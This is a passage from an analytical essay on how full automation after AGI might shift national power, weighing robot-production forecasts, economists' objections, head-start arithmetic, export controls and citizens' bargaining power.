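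In their Epoch forecast, Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible if reducer production expands aggressively. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in use around its fourth year. He considers the two forecasts broadly comparable, but that is true only of the faster Epoch cases.

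These figures suggest that population would remain important for some years after capable robots appeared. Ten million humanoids working around the clock would supply as many hours as about 40 million people, or roughly 1% of the world's workforce. The figures do not rule out a one-year doubling time, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly set aside robots building robots.

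### The economists' objections

Many economists expect far slower growth, partly because the parts of production that improve slowly hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these parts "weak links". In their model every task is essential, so even an infinite supply of most tasks yields only finite output. When they fitted the model to the history of American automation and ran it forward, growth accelerated, but output was only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060.

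That is a forecast of how quickly automation will spread, so it does not directly contradict Binder, who starts from the point where it is complete. One of Jones and Tonetti's three scenarios does end in explosive growth, although for the first 75 years it looks much like the others. They also describe the numbers as very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. Binder argues in his technical series that a prediction of slow growth is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology and not about economics. He is right about that, but it means his calculation cannot show that explosive growth is likely. Vasco Grilo made the same criticism when he reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*

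Binder also considers what happens if a few tasks still need people. If humans must do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

The reply assumes that the freed workers can do the work that remains. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a growth model in which physical tasks are the bottleneck and each skill has its own limited supply of workers. A million former accountants would not help much if the economy lacked people to repair chip-making machines. If the last tasks could never be automated, population would matter again. Each country's economy could grow to about 20 times what its workforce could produce unaided, so a country with ten times as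 many people could still have an economy ten times as large.

The economist Benjamin Jones raised different problems in his review of Davidson's 2021 report on whether AI could cause growth of 30% a year. Such growth would require businesses to replace their equipment very quickly, and the owners and workers who lost out would try to stop it. Most people live in countries that have not managed to use existing technology. Jones also pointed out that whatever becomes abundant becomes cheap, and then adds little to GDP. One combine harvester can bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming is now a couple of percent of the American economy.

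Davidson replied that AI could give a lot of expert advice without new infrastructure, and that places with looser rules would prosper until others copied them. Binder answers the point about GDP by measuring physical output instead. This seems the better measure for military power, since a shell does the same damage however cheap it has become. He similarly argues that childcare may stay expensive because parents want a human to do it, but that this does not stop anyone from building more steelworks.

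Resistance is harder to dismiss. Binder thinks countries would struggle to hold back for long, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that did not. Competition may well make a ban hard to sustain, but it is less clear that it would speed up every planning decision, grid connection and mine.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more generally that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will limit how quickly AI has its effects. They accept that AI will be transformative. Their example is medicine, where AI might find new drugs quickly but clinical trials would still take years unless reformed. They do not discuss robot factories, though a new factory can face similar delays.

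Binder replies that slow adoption would postpone an industrial explosion without preventing it. Since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he considers a few years of delay negligible by comparison. This answer works less well for national power than for the world as a whole, because countries would not all be delayed equally. If industry doubled every year, a country that took three years longer than its rival to approve and build its first robot factories would have one-eighth of the rival's automated industry, even if both had the same AI.

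## Which countries would gain: small rich states, large economies or blocs

Such delays could let a small country overtake a large one. Binder claims that a state with few people could outgun a far larger one if it had automated its industry and the larger state had not. The small state's factories would need no workers to make shells and drones, and its army would need ever fewer soldiers to use them. He adds that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once labour is no longer the limit.

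### How large a head start a small state would need

Suppose a small state has one-twentieth of its rival's output and doubles it every year, while the rival doesn't grow at all. The small state catches up in about 4.3 years, and after ten years it produces about 51 times as much as the rival. But if the rival starts growing at the same rate one year later, the small state has doubled its output only once by then, and it stays at one-tenth of the rival's output for as long as both grow at that rate.

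To match a larger state's production, a small state therefore needs a head start equal to the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio of their sizes. Binder notes that a two-year lead means four times the production, which would close a fourfold gap but not a twentyfold one. If industry doubled every three months, a 13-month lead would close the twentyfold gap. Binder's claim compares the small state with a populous state that has not automated, and it is much less secure if the populous state automates late.

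A small population could even help, because people consume output that the state could otherwise reinvest. Imagine two countries that each have $20 trillion of automated output, one with 10 million people and the other with 500 million. If everyone consumes $20,000 a year, the small country uses 1% of its output and the large one uses half. With consumption fixed at that level, the small country's economy would end up about twice as large, but this advantage matters much less than differences in countries' starting output.

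The small state would also need to buy its first machines. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at the start, so the prices of physical goods would rise. A rich small state could pay those prices, but it would be bidding against much larger economies.

### Land, sunlight and permissive rules

If power shifted from people to natural resources, as Shulman argues it would, some small states would benefit more than others. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Canada and Australia have two or three. Land per head therefore differs more than a thousandfold. However, Shulman was discussing how wealth might be distributed, and a country's total territory matters more to national power than its land per head.

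Solar energy gives a rough idea of how much a country's size matters. If panels with 20% efficiency covered a tenth of the United Arab Emirates, they would produce about 400 gigawatts on average, nearly as much electricity as the United States uses now. Covering all of Singapore would produce less than 30 gigawatts, around four times what Singapore uses. If Singapore's economy ran on local sunlight, it could double only about twice unless it became more energy-efficient.

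The Emirates are also Shulman's example of a permissive state, because they built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering investors favourable rules. If the United States refused to allow the new construction, he thinks the Emirates would allow it and could multiply their income a hundredfold. Their economy is now a little under 2% the size of the American one, so this would make it larger than the American economy is today. That growth would take between six and seven doublings, and the United States would have to keep its restrictions throughout. But Shulman expects such growth abroad to encourage restrictive countries to change their rules.

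Most of the sunlight reaching the Earth falls on oceans and Antarctica, outside any state's territory. Shulman suggests that if waste heat became the limit on industry, states might receive quotas based on population, past economic contribution or a roughly even split. With a quota per person, India would receive over 200 times as much as Singapore. Population would then matter again, as a claim on resources instead of a source of labour, if the most powerful states respected the quotas.

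In space, a head start could matter for much longer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory there, but Shulman considers what would happen if it failed to block industrial expansion. If machines doubled every month, a state with a one-year head start would have multiplied its machines 4,096-fold by the time its rival began, and they might already occupy the Moon and the asteroids. The rival could then have nowhere to put its own machines, even if they were equally good. If machines doubled only once a year, there would still be plenty of room.

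### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If every country's industry doubled once a year, their relative sizes would stay the same. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers superexponential growth, under which larger economies could pull further ahead. He asks whether a country could dominate the world this way without attacking anyone, and sets aside the possibility that others would use force to stop it.

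Davidson's illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. At every moment the economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster. With k = 0.01 and time in years, an economy of size 8 starts by growing at 8% a year and one of size 1 at 1%. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one.

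| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 13.3 | 1.05 | 92.7% |
| 10 | 40.0 | 1.11 | 97.3% |
| 12 | 200.0 | 1.14 | 99.4% |

The larger economy would become infinite after 12.5 years, so the equation must fail before then. The equation includes starting output but not population, so a small state that automated at the same time as a large one would fall further behind every year. This is a much worse outcome for small states than Binder's claim suggests.

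Davidson first considers trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with one another, they would act as one larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. He must mean an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times America's 25% share would exceed 100%. The precedent is weak, since Britain's rise took generations and never brought it close to half of world output. A bloc is more plausible, because the United States and its allies already produce more than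 half.

But no country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would mean rebuilding supply chains such as the one for computer chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It might also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

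The losses might not be equal, though. If a country with 60% of world output shrank to a third of its former size while the others shrank only to two-thirds of theirs, its share would drop to 43%, below the threshold.

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Foreign firms can train their own AI on a rented model's answers or take apart a robot they have bought. Diffusion also undermines the equation directly. A large country can't multiply its factories any faster than a small one using the same methods, so it can grow faster only by learning more and keeping that knowledge to itself.

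In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest, because leaks would fall sharply once AI did the research and no human knew the secrets. This secrecy might protect the design of an AI system, but it wouldn't stop a customer from dismantling an exported robot. A country could refuse to export robots, but it would lose the income and materials it would have received in return.

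The last objection is that a bloc that outgrows the rest could later divide in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal participants can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members might foresee this and refuse to begin. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

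He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent the technology from spreading to other countries. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, since its own companies would want to sell abroad. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

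Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, an extreme case of power without population. A company that started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He considers this unlikely. If the capital doubled every year instead, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, and governments would have plenty of time to intervene.

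### Why existing factories and workers would matter first

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American companies have the best AI. Most of the workers, machines and raw materials that AI needs are in other countries. In his example, American AI instructs workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, and those robots build the next generation in Germany too.

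This gives populous industrial countries an advantage that could outlast the need for their workers. Suppose one country has ten times as many factories and workers as another, and AI-directed human labour raises output by the same proportion in both. The larger country then enters the robot stage with ten times the industrial base. If both industrial bases then double every year, the larger country keeps its tenfold lead, even though neither country needs its workers any longer.

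American companies might own many of these factories, and Davidson asks whether they could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital. But a factory's location may matter more for military power than who owns it, because a government can seize a foreign-owned factory on its territory.

China is the obvious candidate for such an advantage. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's "chokehold" on materials and components for industrial robots and humanoids, including magnets and batteries. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation will prevent China from leading. These problems are serious for an economy that needs customers for its goods, but they might matter less in an investment boom, when idle factories could start making robots.

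### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed this question in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* in January 2026. They considered why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether those regimes could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. The economist Phil Trammell discussed a similar question on Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast in March 2026.

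An authoritarian government might have an advantage because it could hold down consumption and override local objections to factories and power lines. Suppose a democracy and an authoritarian state start at the same size, but the democracy begins two years earlier and reinvests only half its output. With Binder's doubling times of 20 months for the democracy and a year for its rival, the authoritarian state would catch up three years after it began. The democracy could avoid this by reinvesting more, and might well do so if it felt threatened.

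Davidson and MacAskill also discussed why having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from economies having recently doubled about every 30 years. But the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's, or three doublings, and American technology is not 90 years ahead. A larger GDP implies a technological lead only if the extra output comes from better technology. In Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology beyond AGI, a country with twice the output would have more weapons but not better ones.

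### Countries without frontier AI

All these scenarios assume that a country can get the AI. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Anton Leicht warns that 193 countries, including India, the world's most populous, have no developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Leicht assumes that AI progress continues and that American companies receive most of the gains. He argues that countries without a frontier developer might still grow richer but would lose their influence over those with the best AI.

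Binder's evidence comes from American restrictions in 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a list of approved users that included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to expand access, the US government intervened. An executive order later gave the government exclusive use of new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The government also used export controls to cut off foreign access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, though Binder describes this as temporary.

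These episodes make Davidson's scenario of a bloc blocking diffusion more credible because they show that a government can restrict access quickly, but they don't show that it can do so for long. By late May, according to Leicht, a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. If a two-month lag in AI caused a two-month lag in industry, the leader would have 12% more industry than the follower if industry doubled every year, and four times as much if it doubled every month. Leicht worries that the effects of a permanent lag would compound, but the ratio of the leader's industry to the follower's would stay the same if the doubling time were constant.

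Leicht advises middle powers against trying to build a complete AI industry of their own. They could instead host American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, or specialise in things the leaders can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers. None of these positions depends on a large population. Leicht accepts that they would not last forever, and in a fully automated economy the leader could eventually learn to make such products itself.

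### Population in a partly automated economy

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, by the economists Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), simulates a world in which machines take over much, but not all, of the work. The model divides the world into 17 regions and uses the United Nations' population forecasts. Each region can keep its old production methods or adopt more automated ones. In the "transformative AI" scenario, capital's share of American income rises from 34% in 2017 to 60% by 2050. Workers still receive the other 40%, so the scenario is well short of AGI as Shulman and Binder imagine it.

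The table gives the shares of world GDP under the UN's 2024 population forecast.

| Region | 2017 | 2100, recent automation trends | 2100, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16% | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| China | 17% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |

In the model, automation helps the United States because the country has expensive workers and the highest productivity of the large economies, so it adopts the new methods at once. China waits until 2042 because its labour is cheap, and India and Sub-Saharan Africa do not adopt them this century. Investment moves to the countries that automate first, so in 2050 American output is 90% higher than it would otherwise be, while world output is only 2% higher. The prediction that China would wait so long is doubtful, since it has installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in recent years.

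Population still matters a great deal in this scenario. Between 2017 and 2024, the UN halved its forecast of the number of Chinese people aged 25 to 54 in 2100, from 340 million to 170 million. This change reduces China's output in 2100 by 48% if recent automation trends continue, and still by 45% with transformative AI. In a run of the model without transformative AI, ending immigration to the United States would reduce its population in 2100 by 36% and its output by 39%.

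The production function explains why. Let capital's share be α, so that Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), and let capital move between countries until it earns the same return r everywhere. Leaving out taxes and depreciation, each country then has K = αY/r, and substituting this gives

Y = A^(1/(1−α)) · (α/r)^(α/(1−α)) · L

Output is proportional to labour whether capital's share is 34% or 60%. Halving the workforce halves output, because capital leaves along with the workers. By raising capital's share, automation increases the gain from higher productivity. If one country's total factor productivity is 32% higher than another's, its output per worker is about 1.5 times as high when capital's share is 34% and twice as high when it is 60%.

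In this kind of model, population stays important until machines can replace all the remaining labour, rather than gradually mattering less as automation advances. A shrinking population could therefore still weaken a country that has automated most of its work.

### What rulers would still need from their citizens

If machines did replace the remaining labour, states could become stronger and their citizens weaker. Binder argues that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. He compares citizens to horses, which worked the fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". On Forethought's podcast, Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation similarly discussed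 why states after AGI might look "more like Dubai than Denmark".

Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil, and it has remained one. But Norway still depends on its citizens for most of its work and for its defence, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens for either.

Shulman is more optimistic about living standards. Governments already redistribute a large part of national output, and if output rose a hundredfold, redistributing the same share would make everyone rich by today's standards. Binder agrees that machines could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. Shulman's argument depends on citizens keeping some political influence or rulers remaining willing to share. Citizens would have the most bargaining power before full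 automation, while the state still needed them to build the robots.
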